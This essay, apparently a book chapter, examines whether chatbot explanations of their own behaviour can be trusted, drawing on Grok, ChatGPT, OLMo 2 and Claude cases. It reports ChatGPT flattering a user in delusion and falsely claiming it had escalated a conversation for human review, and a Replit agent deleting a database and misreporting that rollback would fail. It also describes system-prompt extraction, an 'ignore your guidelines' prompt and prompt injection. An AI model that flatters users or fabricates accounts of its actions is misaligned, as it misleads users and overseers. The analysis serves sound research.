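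Willison got Grok to show him its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and found nothing about Musk in either. His best guess was that the model connected being "Grok 4" with xAI, and xAI with its owner, Musk, so it often checked Musk's views when asked for its own opinion. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, he got a much longer answer with a comparison table. That result fits his guess, but it comes from a single run.

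On July 15, xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It wrote that when someone asks Grok 4 what it thinks, the model reasons that as an AI it has no opinion but, knowing that it is Grok 4 by xAI, searches for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI could examine far more conversations than Willison could, which makes its account more credible than his guess. But it did not publish its analysis or mention whether anything in Grok's training had encouraged the behavior.

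### From remark to headline and back

xAI's statement also dealt with a question that sounds harmless, "What is your surname?" Grok 4 had none, so it searched the internet, and its searches turned up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler".

On July 8 Grok, then running on Grok 3, called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X. The next day the name was in the headline of Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By July 13 users were reporting that Grok 4 Heavy gave its surname as "Hitler". Tech Issues Today, which covered these reports, mentioned speculation that Grok had picked up the answer from online discussion of the earlier incident, and two days later xAI gave much the same explanation. If the company is right, the surname came from public reaction to another model's posts and was not evidence of how xAI had trained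 Grok 4.

xAI responded by adding lines to its prompts, which Willison copied from the published repository. One required answers to come from independent analysis and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another warned Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on questions about itself, and told it to rely on its own knowledge and not to search. xAI later appended "even when asked".

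This is a reasonable way to keep a week-old joke out of Grok's answers. But it makes self-reports harder to trace, because a model that does not search leaves no search log. It also stops working once the coverage is old enough to be in the training data. xAI gives May 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Grok 4.7, its flagship model in September 2026, so the training data could include a year of articles about the "appeal to the right" reply and ten months of articles about MechaHitler. For such a model, "your own knowledge" may well consist of press coverage, and turning search off would not remove it.

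Press coverage can also lend authority to a chatbot's remark. In January 2026, after Grok had generated a sexualized image of two young girls, a user told it to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Grok generated a note attributing the image to "a failure in safeguards" and stating that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) names Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC among the outlets that reported an apology or a promised fix, and complains that most of the coverage didn't mention the user's request. Grok also wrote "a defiant non-apology" when another user asked for one.

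xAI itself had admitted nothing. Its only official response was an automatic email reading "Legacy media lies", according to User Mag, which also recorded a Reuters headline that gave "safeguard lapses" as the cause and Grok as the source. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) argues that text from a chatbot is not a corporate statement, and that a reporter who gets such an email from the company should make the email the story.

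Reuters later changed its headline, but the original wording remained in the article's web address. A model that searches for the cause of the incident can now find "safeguard lapses" in a report from a major news agency, and a reader who sees Reuters cited is unlikely to guess that the explanation began as Grok's answer to a writing request. The explanation may be correct, since no safeguard stopped the image. The promised review is more doubtful, because Techdirt notes that several days later Wired counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed that Grok had published in under five minutes.

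### A forecast of the next version

Grok also made a fairly accurate prediction about its training. On June 21, 2025, someone asked it what would be different in its next version. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes Grok's answer that xAI would likely "aim to reduce content perceived as overly progressive", such as a heavy emphasis on social justice, to fit "‘truth’ as Elon sees it". Later that day, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training Grok. Two weeks later, xAI changed Grok's prompt to permit politically incorrect claims.

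Musk had been complaining openly about Grok for days. *Elon Musk says he wants to "fix" Grok after the AI disagrees with him* (Andrei, 2025) covered his intention on June 19. He had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and the Business Insider investigation had already described annotators training Grok not to use terms like LGBTQ+ unprompted. Anyone following the news could have made the same forecast as Grok, including the word "likely", so the order of events need not mean that Grok knew of the plan before the public did.

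Grok also probably had no inside information, unless xAI had put its plans for the next version into Grok's training or prompt. It is also unclear whether the forecast came true. The new prompt fits it, but the forecast was about a new version of Grok, and the New York Times tested only prompts.

Musk's plan had more distinctive parts. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reports that he intended to have Grok 3.5, which he considered renaming Grok 4, "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain on the result. Grok mentions neither this nor Musk's request for politically incorrect facts in the statements Czopek quotes. If Grok had described that request a few hours before Musk posted it, press coverage would have been a much less convincing explanation for Grok's statements.

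## Explanations invented to fit the question

A chatbot will usually explain itself even when neither its instructions nor the press contains an explanation. On August 11, 2025, X suspended Grok's account for about 20 minutes, with only a standard notice about suspending accounts that violate its rules. The Daily Beast's *X Suspends Elon’s Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again* quotes two of Grok's later exchanges with users. One user asked why X had suspended it, and Grok blamed "inappropriate posts" that xAI had since removed. Another asked whether it was true that X had suspended it, and Grok answered, "No, it's not true."

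Grok presumably had equally little evidence in both conversations, but the questions differed, and it gave the kind of answer each one suggested.

### How the question shapes the answer

A question that starts with "why" presupposes that the thing happened. In the text that models learn from, the reply to "Why did you leave?" is nearly always a reason and rarely a denial that anyone left. A reason is therefore the most likely continuation, so the model begins to write one. Once it has written "My account was suspended after I", the most likely continuations are events that people already associate with Grok and with suspensions. The model can do all of this without any information about the actual suspension.

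The question "Is it true that X suspended you?" can be answered yes or no. Users on X constantly tag Grok to ask whether a post is true, and its denial that it was suspended reads like one of its fact-checks: "Rumors like this often spread quickly—likely misinformation."

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but the incentives often discourage that answer. In September 2025 three OpenAI researchers and the computer scientist Santosh Vempala published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which concluded that most mainstream evaluations reward guessing. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, they asked an OpenAI model for one author's birthday and got three wrong answers.

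The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing always beats admitting ignorance, however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead costs *w* points, the average is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*w*

and guessing pays only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With a penalty of three points, the model would have to be more than 75% sure.

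Questions about a chatbot's own history probably encourage invented answers more than questions about birthdays do, because the people who rate the answers have no answer key. An annotator who compares two replies to "Why did you change?" can judge which is clearer and more complete, but usually not which is true, and so may well prefer a fluent invention to an honest "I don't know."

Ratings can also reward agreement with the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The day after Grok's suspension, a user asked it how dangerous it was for a few people to decide where AI goes next. Grok began its reply "Yes, I agree" and warned that personal agendas could skew priorities. The passage quoted in Mediaite's *Grok Rips Elon Musk’s Leadership of AI* doesn't name Musk. The user had supplied the criticism, but the headline presented Grok's agreement as an attack on its owner.

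### Grok's explanations of its suspension

Reporters collected a remarkable number of explanations within a few days. Al-Sibai, in *Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated*, Gizmodo (2025) and VICE between them quote or describe these:

- Grok had stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza, and users had probably reported the posts en masse;
- it had made "inappropriate posts", and xAI had removed them and added safeguards against hate speech;
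- a "glitch" had caused the inappropriate posts, in one version with "earlier incidents in July" as a further cause;
- there had been bugs, or a July update had made Grok "more engaging" and "less politically correct", so that more people flagged it;
- nothing had happened, and the screenshots of the suspended account were "fabricated".

The denial contradicts all the other accounts. Some of those could be combined, since X might have treated a post about Gaza as hate speech, but saying the bot was punished for a considered opinion is different from saying it malfunctioned.

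Nearly all of Grok's explanations could have come from public material. The notice on its page implied that it had broken a rule, and Grok was already notorious for several things that might qualify. The reply about removed posts and new safeguards would have been a fair summary of events in July, when the antisemitic posts forced xAI to delete material and promise an overhaul. Grok may also have picked up guesses from X users through search, in which case those users partly invented the explanations. The denial required even less information. "If [my account] were suspended," Grok wrote, "I couldn't reply to you!" That reasoning is sound for the present, but it doesn't show whether the account had been suspended an hour earlier, and Grok had no memory of that time.

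The Gaza explanation was the most specific and attracted the most attention. Al-Sibai looked for the post that had supposedly caused the suspension and could not find it, and Gizmodo could not verify the screenshots in which Grok gave this explanation. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) reports that Grok did call the war a genocide in replies to several users, but it dates the first such remark to March, which leaves open why X would have waited until August.

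Musk replied to the Gaza explanation that the suspension "was just a dumb error" and that "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended." He owned both companies and could have found out the cause, but he did not say what the error was. He also had an obvious interest in denying that X had punished a political opinion. His claim that Grok didn't know the reason is easier to accept, because Grok's contradictory answers support it independently of his word.

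Several outlets nevertheless gave one of Grok's explanations as the cause. The New Arab wrote in its headline that X suspended Grok "over" the Gaza posts. Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025) uses the weaker "after", though most readers will take it to mean the same thing. The Daily Beast chose the hate-speech explanation and wrote that X had banned the bot "after Grok itself admitted" to it, but Grok produced the supposed admission after it was reinstated. Gizmodo's opening gives the vague phrase "inappropriate posts" as the reason for the suspension, although the phrase came from Grok and the article later calls Grok's answers contradictory. Mediaite's headline, *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended*, accurately attributes the claim to Grok but still suggests that Grok could know why it was suspended.

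Grok had also accused Musk and xAI of "censoring me" and named Musk as the person most likely to have tampered with its prompt. VICE's writer suggested that, if Grok were ever found to be sentient, this would be a good example of an AI rebelling against its creator. A simpler reading is that users had a theory about Musk and asked Grok about it.

### ChatGPT's "stunning moment of self reflection"

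ChatGPT had produced a more moving confession the month before. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) is about Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum who asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. It praised the theory, and when he asked whether he was unwell, it answered, "No. Not by any clinical standard." He went into hospital twice in May with manic episodes.

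His mother, Dawn Gajdosik, read the chat log and then typed "please self-report what went wrong." ChatGPT replied that it had "failed to interrupt what could resemble a manic or dissociative episode" and had given "the illusion of sentient companionship." The newspaper noted that she had not mentioned her son's condition.

She had said in her request that something had gone wrong, and the conversation contained plenty of evidence of what it was. Irwin had told ChatGPT that he hoped he wasn't crazy, and that his mother thought he had been acting crazy all day. If at least some of this was still in the model's context, ChatGPT could have written the self-report by summarizing it. The self-report seems to describe the conversation fairly accurately, and the Journal had the full log to compare it with.

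But a few weeks earlier, ChatGPT had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. When Irwin told it that his mother was worried, it replied, "She thought you were spiraling. You were ascending." Irwin was looking for reassurance, his mother was looking for an account of a failure, and ChatGPT gave each of them what they asked for. Because the admission depended so heavily on who was asking, it is poor evidence that the model recognized its mistake, let alone that it would avoid repeating it with the next user.

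The self-report also lists things that ChatGPT should have done, such as reminding Irwin that it was a language model, but doesn't explain why it flattered him. The useful evidence on that question came from people. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model in April because it was overly flattering, and Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at the company, told the Journal that work on sycophancy was "being traded off against shipping new models". This evidence is still incomplete, because Irwin's worst conversations took place in May, after the withdrawal.

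The Journal's push notification described the reply as "a stunning moment of self reflection". Parker Molloy objected the next day in the Present Age article *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*. She argued that ChatGPT had only predicted what an analysis of wrongdoing would look like, by the same process it uses to write a recipe, and so had not admitted anything. She also thought the framing hid the real story, which was OpenAI's decision to keep shipping a product whose risks it knew about.

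Her point about responsibility is convincing. Her point about prediction proves less than she wanted, since prediction can also produce a perfectly good recipe. How far to trust the text depends on whether the model had anything to base it on. It had a basis for its summary of the chat log, but there is no sign that it had one for its claims of remorse or a change of heart.

### A report that ChatGPT never filed

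Follow-up questions may produce more invention instead of exposing it, as happened to Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. Over about three weeks in 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation of more than a million words.

Duck Soup's *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces Adler's account of what Brooks did after he realized the discovery was a delusion. Brooks told ChatGPT that someone needed to report this to OpenAI, and it answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks, suspicious, asked whether that was true. ChatGPT said it was, that his distressed language had automatically triggered a "critical internal system-level moderation flag", and that it had also triggered one manually. Hours later he typed "Status of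 self report", and ChatGPT replied that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

None of this had happened, and ChatGPT had no means of starting a human review. Each of Brooks's messages assumed the previous claim was true, and each reply added the kind of detail a real incident system would have.

The details made an expert doubt what he knew. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler recalls that after four years at OpenAI he knew the chatbot lacked this ability, but that it was "so convincing and so adamant" that he began to wonder. He asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not do it. An outsider would have had no such contact. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support staff, they sent him advice on changing the name that ChatGPT called him.

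Part of what ChatGPT made up was close to the truth. Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the conversation could have triggered automatic warnings. But Wilkins notes in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that ChatGPT has no access to the system that flags conversations, so even if a flag had gone up that day, ChatGPT's claim about it would have been right only by luck.

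Nolan writes that the bot was lying. That implies an intention to deceive, which the transcript can't establish. The replies fit confabulation just as well, where a model produces a plausible account without access to the facts and without intending to deceive. Either way, Brooks believed for a while that OpenAI was dealing with the matter.

### An apology in any tone

In January 2026, after Grok had generated a sexualized image of two young girls, users ran something close to a controlled comparison by having it write both a heartfelt note and a defiant one. In the heartfelt note, Grok admitted that safeguards had failed and expressed deep regret. In the defiant one, it wrote, "It's just pixels," and added that xAI was "revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities". Techdirt reports that several people also had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of Jar Jar Binks, a clownish character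 from *Star Wars*.

Both letters say that Grok generated an image and that people objected, which anyone could see on X. They differ on whether this was a failure, whether there was anything to regret, and what xAI's attitude was. Reporters cited the apology on those same points. The Present Age quotes CNBC's report that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. If the defiant version had circulated first, the same newsrooms might have reported that xAI was unrepentant, with just as little justification.

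### The case against asking

In August 2025, Ars Technica and The Verge published articles arguing that it is a mistake to ask chatbots to explain themselves. Both discussed Grok's suspension. Ars Technica also discussed a Replit coding agent that deleted a customer's database and told him a rollback would not work. But Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data, and Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, stated that rollbacks cover database changes.

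Together, the articles make roughly four claims. There is no lasting person to question, only a program that composes each reply afresh. The program cannot see its own training or the software around it. It produces statistically likely text rather than a record of events. The wording of the question pushes the reply toward whatever the user already suspects or fears.

Every self-report a model gives is likely text, including the true ones, so that description can't be used to tell true reports from false ones. Grok told users the Gaza story by the same process it used to recite the February 2025 instruction about Musk and Trump, which xAI confirmed was real.

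The model giving the reply also always lacks a continuous memory of its past. This matters a great deal when the answer depends on remembering an event, as it did with the suspension, but less when the model is describing settled habits. The same weights produce all of its replies, so a habit stored in them could show up in every conversation.

A model that explains its behavior by saying "they trained me to" has no access to the training it describes, though it does have access to its instructions and the earlier parts of the conversation. Training may still leave the model with usable information about how it behaves now. Researchers can test this by giving a behavior a known cause and checking whether the model names it.

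The wording of a question probably affects every self-report to some extent, but the effect should be smaller when the model has a source for its answer. If the system prompt contains the relevant sentence, that sentence favors the same answer however the user phrases the question. Without a source, the model has little besides the question to work from. Long interviews in which a researcher plays therapist are especially susceptible to the effects of wording, because each question adds to the story that the next answer has to fit.

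The journalists were therefore right about their own examples. X's enforcement system is separate from Grok, and nothing suggests that it had sent Grok a reason for the suspension. But "don't ask" is too strong as a general rule. People who followed it in February 2025 would not have found the instruction about Musk and Trump. It makes more sense to ask, then work out what the model could have read before treating its answer as evidence.

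### A check that a reader can run

Since wording matters most when the model has no source, changing the wording is a cheap way to find out whether it has one. Take the ChatGPT user from August 2026 whose answers had become short. With memory, custom instructions and web search switched off, and a new chat for each attempt, the user could ask three questions ten times each:

- "Why have your answers become shorter since the last update?"
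- "Why have your answers become longer since the last update?"
- "Why did the Heron update make you give more historical examples?" (OpenAI has announced no update of that name.)

The number to look at is how often the model goes along with each question. Suppose that it explains the shorter answers in nine chats out of ten, and the longer answers in nine out of ten as well. Its willingness to explain is then equally likely whether the change is real or not. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

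0.9 / 0.9 = 1

A ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. If the model instead accepted the false questions only twice in ten, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, which would modestly support the claim that the answers got shorter, but not the cause the model gave. To check the cause, the user can compare the model's ten explanations of the shorter answers. If some attribute the change to new training, others to a new prompt and others to the user's own questions, the model is probably guessing, as Grok was about its suspension. Ten chats per question give only a rough estimate, but that is enough to detect a model that agrees with everything.

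The invented update should sound plausible, because a model may reject an absurd one merely for being absurd. But a model may not reject even an absurd claim. *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on AI Weirdness, describes asking ChatGPT to revisit a made-up conversation in which it had urged a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT apologized.

Developers have since replaced all the Grok and ChatGPT models quoted above, and newer ones may well reject more false premises. The check works on any version, but it can only catch guessing. If a model rejects the questions with false premises and gives the same cause every time, its answer has some source, but that source could be an article in its pretraining data or a line about itself that its developer trained it to repeat, rather than knowledge of its own training.

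## Self-descriptions learned in post-training

If a chatbot gives the same explanation for its behavior in every conversation, it may be repeating text its developer taught it. Developers have good reason to teach a model what to say about itself, since its training data contains far more text about people than about chatbots. When Šekrst asked the finished version of OLMo 2 to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with some entries mentioning a jog through a park or waking to birdsong.

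### How a model learns its own story

A developer can start with example dialogues, such as one in which a user asks the assistant who made it, and the assistant names the company and adds a sentence about its training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each word of that reply, given the words before it. After enough similar dialogues, the model will give the reply, or a close variant, to most users who ask a similar question. Preference training then favors the variants that annotators like best.

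None of these steps checks whether the reply describes the model accurately. If a developer put the sentence "I was trained to be concise" into a thousand dialogues in which all the answers were long, the model would probably learn to give long answers and to say that its training had made it concise. The same calculation would teach the model a true self-description if the sentence were accurate.

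Some of the texts that developers use to teach models about themselves contain claims about causes. Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. *Claude's Constitution* says that Anthropic "inevitably shapes Claude's personality, identity, and self-perception". One of the facts that Anthropic wants Claude to know about itself is that its character "emerged through training". When Claude tells a user this, it is giving a true causal self-report that its developer wrote for it, much as a new employee can recite how the company was founded.

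### Tracing a phrase through training

Outsiders can't normally tell which of a commercial chatbot's phrases came from post-training, because companies keep the data private. Šekrst avoided this problem by testing two families of small models whose developers had released both intermediate versions and training texts. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a text collection from before chatbot transcripts were common online, while OLMo 2's pretraining data includes such transcripts. Šekrst tested 66 versions saved during pretraining, 34 of Pythia and 32 of OLMo 2, as well as the versions of OLMo 2 produced by three stages of post-training. The main experiments produced about 90,000 continuations.

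For one prompt, Šekrst gave OLMo 2 the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of pretraining, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" had 0.13%. After supervised fine-tuning, "feelings" had 24.6%.

That figure applies to one word after one leading phrase. Across several kinds of prompts, the rate at which OLMo 2 referred to itself in the first person as an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1% at the same stage.

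The training texts contain a likely reason. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection that closely resembles OLMo 2's pretraining data, and about 2,660 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues.

OLMo 2 did not pick up this way of talking during pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to because of all the chatbot transcripts on the web. Of the cases where the pretrained versions wrote in the first person as an AI, 74% came from a prompt that asked them to continue a story about a chatbot. Pretraining had taught the model to write such a character, and fine-tuning on a far smaller set of texts made it normally answer as that character.

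Preference optimization then suppressed some of the remaining claims. Šekrst asked the model ten questions, most of them about its inner life, such as whether it was conscious or afraid of being shut down. At this stage, the share of answers that claimed what the question asked about fell from 25.2% to 12.4%, while the share that denied it rose from 44.0% to 61.2%.

Small changes to the input could undo the new habit. When asked plainly whether it was conscious, the released model answered no in 23 of 25 attempts. When Šekrst added an instruction to ignore its guidelines on the subject, it answered yes in 19 of 25. On the ten questions, removing the markers that chat software puts around each message raised the share of the released model's answers that claimed an inner life from 8.0% to 32.4%, close to the 30.0% measured before any post-training.

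Šekrst concludes that neither the claims nor the denials count as testimony, since nobody has shown that they depend on the state they report. The annotators who choose between answers have no access to that state, so the same training would have produced the denials at the same rate even if they were false.

Annotators can't check a model's claims about its training, but the developer has the records and can write accurate statements about training into the post-training dialogues. A model that repeats those statements is about as reliable on the subject, and about as likely to be out of date, as the developer's website.

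It is unclear how well these figures apply to commercial chatbots. The largest model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and Šekrst tested it at only two points. All the post-training results come from a single model with about one billion parameters. Commercial chatbots are far larger and go through much more post-training, which could make their self-descriptions steadier, more varied or both.

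There is some evidence of the same process in a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic noticed that the model hedged a great deal when asked about its experiences, with lines such as "I genuinely don't know what I am." The company looked for the source of the hedging with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example changed the probability of a given output. According to the model's system card, as quoted in *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?*, the search often turned up training data about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over its consciousness. Anthropic found this "relatively unsurprising", because the constitution raises the same doubts. Influence functions give only an estimate, and retraining the model without those examples would be a firmer test. But if the estimate is right, a model can learn to express uncertainty about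 itself from its training data, just as it can learn to express confidence.

### ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients

Commercial models can also produce long, emotional stories about their training. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that the models were psychotherapy clients, promised to keep them "safe, supported and heard", and asked them questions written for human patients. No prompt suggested that training had been harsh.

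The models brought up their training themselves and used it to explain their present habits. Grok wrote that its early fine-tuning still influenced how it approached sensitive topics, as "a built in caution that makes me second guess my initial impulses". Gemini called reinforcement learning its adolescence, under "Strict Parents", and wrote that it had "learned to fear the loss function", the measure of error that training tries to reduce. ChatGPT was more guarded and focused on its shame about mistakes. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client and said it had no feelings.

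In the July 2026 version of the study, Khadangi and colleagues tested how much these stories depended on the setting. They ran 525 sessions with two versions of ChatGPT, two of Grok and one of Gemini, producing 7,600 coded records. Without seeing which condition an answer came from, they coded the open-ended answers for eleven themes, including punishment or shame, pressure from evaluation, fear of replacement, and limits or constraints.

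In half of one experiment's 200 sessions, researchers asked each question in a new chat, so the model could not see its earlier answers. These sessions still produced 96.4% as many themes in total as the continuous conversations.

In another experiment, the researchers contradicted the story after the fifth question. They gave the model a summary to treat as authoritative, in which it did not see evaluation or constraints as punishment and did not expect to be replaced. The number of themes did not detectably fall. It was slightly higher than in uninterrupted sessions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

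The emotional tone was much less stable. In a further 100 sessions, the researchers varied the interviewer's manner and then gave the model the GAD-7, a seven-question test for anxiety. With a warm and supportive therapist, 80% of sessions produced scores that would count as moderate or severe anxiety in a person. The figure was 96% with a cognitive therapist, who had the model restate each answer in a more balanced way. It was zero with a neutral interviewer and in a version that invited the model to speak up if talk of feelings would be misleading, although the model declined the test in one session of that version. The models recognized the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so a failure to recognize it can't explain the difference.

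Khadangi and colleagues interpret this as an "alignment conflict schema", a stable tendency to organize self-descriptions around training, evaluation and constraint. In their view, the tendency exists before a conversation starts, the conversation amplifies it, and the interviewer's manner determines how emotional it sounds. They say the term describes the models' output, and they make no claim about suffering or any particular mechanism inside the model.

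Much of this is convincing. If a model had built its story entirely from its own earlier answers, starting a new chat for every question should have reduced the themes far more than it did. The earlier answers had some influence, since the number of themes per answer rose during a continuous conversation and fell across the same questions in separate chats. The themes also came up when the researchers replaced the therapist with a workplace performance review, and they became more frequent with Grok.

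But the total number of themes is a rather blunt measure. It counts plain references to training and limits along with punishment and shame, so a model can score highly by describing itself accurately. When the researchers had models refer to themselves only as "the model" and avoid emotional language, the total barely changed, yet punishment and shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while limits or constraints came up in 99% of them. The most persistent part of the story was that a developer had trained the model and restricted what it could do, which is true of every commercial chatbot. In the contradiction experiment, too, a model could have accepted the correction and switched to technical language without lowering its total.

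The resets also left some of the prompting in place. Each new chat repeated the session's opening instructions, which set up therapy in half of the sessions and an autobiographical interview in the other half. The question that followed often suggested a theme. "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?" drew the most themes, about 4.5 per answer. Khadangi and colleagues treat it as significant that first answers averaged 2.33 themes with or without resets, but this was to be expected because the first question came in a new chat either way.

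The case against role-play is the weakest part of the argument. The performance review makes it less likely that the models are following a script specific to therapy. But a model could just as well have learned a more general script for how an AI talks about itself, from science fiction, news articles and technical papers, and that script would appear in both settings. It is hard to see how such a script would differ in practice from a schema.

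The study also can't show at which stage of training the models picked up the story, since it tested only finished products. Khadangi and colleagues note that therapy blogs and trauma memoirs in the pretraining data could have supplied the material. Claude's refusals suggest that post-training strongly affects whether a model tells the story at all. The researchers propose comparing versions from different stages of training, much as Šekrst did with OLMo 2.

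### Why a stable story can be false

Every session with a model uses the same weights, so a mistake stored in them can come up every time. Five hundred conversations with the model are therefore not five hundred independent sources. Repeating a question can expose guesses, but it doesn't separate true learned statements from false ones. Both can be equally stable, and when they are, a consistent answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

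In a fairly clear example, Gemini described "a specific memory" of a "100 Billion Dollar Error" that had "fundamentally changed my personality". The error was a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in a February 2023 advertisement for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The market value of Google's parent company then fell by about $100 billion. The model was a version of Gemini 3, which Google released more than two years later. Newspapers around the world had covered the mistake, so Gemini could have learned about it from them. Even if it told this story in every session, it would still be presenting news as a memory.

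Developers also train directly for stability. Askell and colleagues want Claude's core identity to stay the same across very different conversations. They ask it to be consistent and to predict its own behavior accurately, and they encourage it to hold firm when someone tries to convince it that its "true self" is different. This is sensible, given how easily OLMo 2 changed its answers, but a model's consistency under pressure may then come from training for consistency. Such a model might even reject a correction that was right.

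A more informative test would change the facts and check whether the story changes too. Khadangi and colleagues suggest assigning a model a different identity. If Gemini were told it was another company's chatbot and still described the same strict parents, the story would probably have little to do with Gemini's own training.

### The document that Claude recited

Learned text can still be very good evidence, and the best example comes from Claude Opus 4.5. In late 2025 Richard Weiss, described as an "AI tinkerer" in Tangermann's *Anthropic's "Soul Overview" for Claude Has Leaked*, was trying to extract the new model's system prompt. Several of the results included a section named "soul_overview". Weiss knew that recent Claude models often invented sections of their prompts, so he regenerated the reply ten times. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that the text came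 out the same each time, except for one missing parenthetical remark. Weiss ended up with a document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's values and Anthropic's reasons for them.

Near-identical replies point to memorized text because a model samples its words at random. The chance that it produces one particular passage of *n* tokens is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in it:

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

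Suppose a model is composing a new 1,000-token passage and each token has a probability of 90%, which is high. The chance of producing the same passage again is then 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. To reproduce it nine times in ten, the model would need a typical token probability of about 99.99%. A model rarely assigns probabilities that high to a thousand tokens in a row unless it is copying them from its context or has trained on the passage, usually many times.

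This reasoning depends on how the samples are taken. If a programmer turns off the randomness, the model always picks the most probable token, so even an invented answer may be the same every time. The model also must not see its earlier attempts, or it may copy them.

Investigators must also rule out that the text was in the model's context all along. The published system prompt for Opus 4.5 was much too short to contain it. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) gives the length of the final constitution as over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the prompt. But companies don't always publish everything in a model's context, and Willison waited for confirmation before writing about the document.

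In early December, Amanda Askell, who is in charge of shaping Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was "based on a real document" and that "we did train Claude on it", including with supervised learning. She wrote that extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Her statement supports the text as a whole but doesn't confirm any particular sentence.

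Askell also mentioned that people at Anthropic had come to call the document the "soul doc", a name Claude had evidently picked up. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) later reported the same nickname. Grok's claim that xAI had tried to make it appeal to the right had already appeared in the press. Weiss's extraction, however, included thousands of words that Anthropic had not published, and the company then confirmed that they were substantially right.

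Claude got the words right but made one mistake, which was to present the document as part of its system prompt when Anthropic had used it in training. This is what one would expect if a model memorizes a passage without storing where it learned it.

Anthropic published the constitution on January 21, 2026. Two of its employees, who shared the announcement on a forum as *Claude's new constitution*, noted that it kept almost all the content of the earlier document and was more than twice as long. Comparing the extraction with the published text is a poor way to measure Claude's accuracy. In the extraction, Anthropic's strategy "isn't cognitive dissonance but rather a calculated bet", while the published text keeps the calculated bet but has "a contradiction" in place of cognitive dissonance. Claude may have misremembered the phrase, or Anthropic may have rewritten it, since Askell had said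 that the company was still revising the document. Finding out would require the version used to train Opus 4.5.

### From a training text to a behavior

Together with Askell's confirmation, the extraction established that Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.5 on a text very much like the one it recited, but not that the text explains the model's behavior. Willison noticed an instruction in the text to watch out for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. He suggested that this could help explain why Opus resisted such attacks better than other models.

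The passage could have made Opus more resistant to prompt injection, but there are other plausible explanations. Anthropic may also have trained the model on examples of these attacks, and a more capable model may notice more of them anyway. To find out how much the passage contributed, Anthropic would have to train a second copy of Opus without it and test both copies against the attacks. Willison adds that Opus was still vulnerable to prompt injection, so memorizing the rule evidently did not guarantee that the model would follow it.

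The way Anthropic uses its constitution in training leaves plenty of room for such gaps. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of training data. Some of this data helps the model learn and understand the constitution. The rest includes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. A model could learn the constitution's wording very well from the first kind of data and still learn the behavior poorly from the sample responses and rankings.

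Anthropic states that the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior". The company can judge this far better than Claude can, because it can compare models with different training, though the announcement does not report any such comparison. Anthropic also asks readers to keep in mind the "gap between intention and reality". If Claude explains a cautious answer with a reason taken from the constitution, the user has probably learned something true about what Anthropic wanted, but still doesn't know whether that passage caused the caution.

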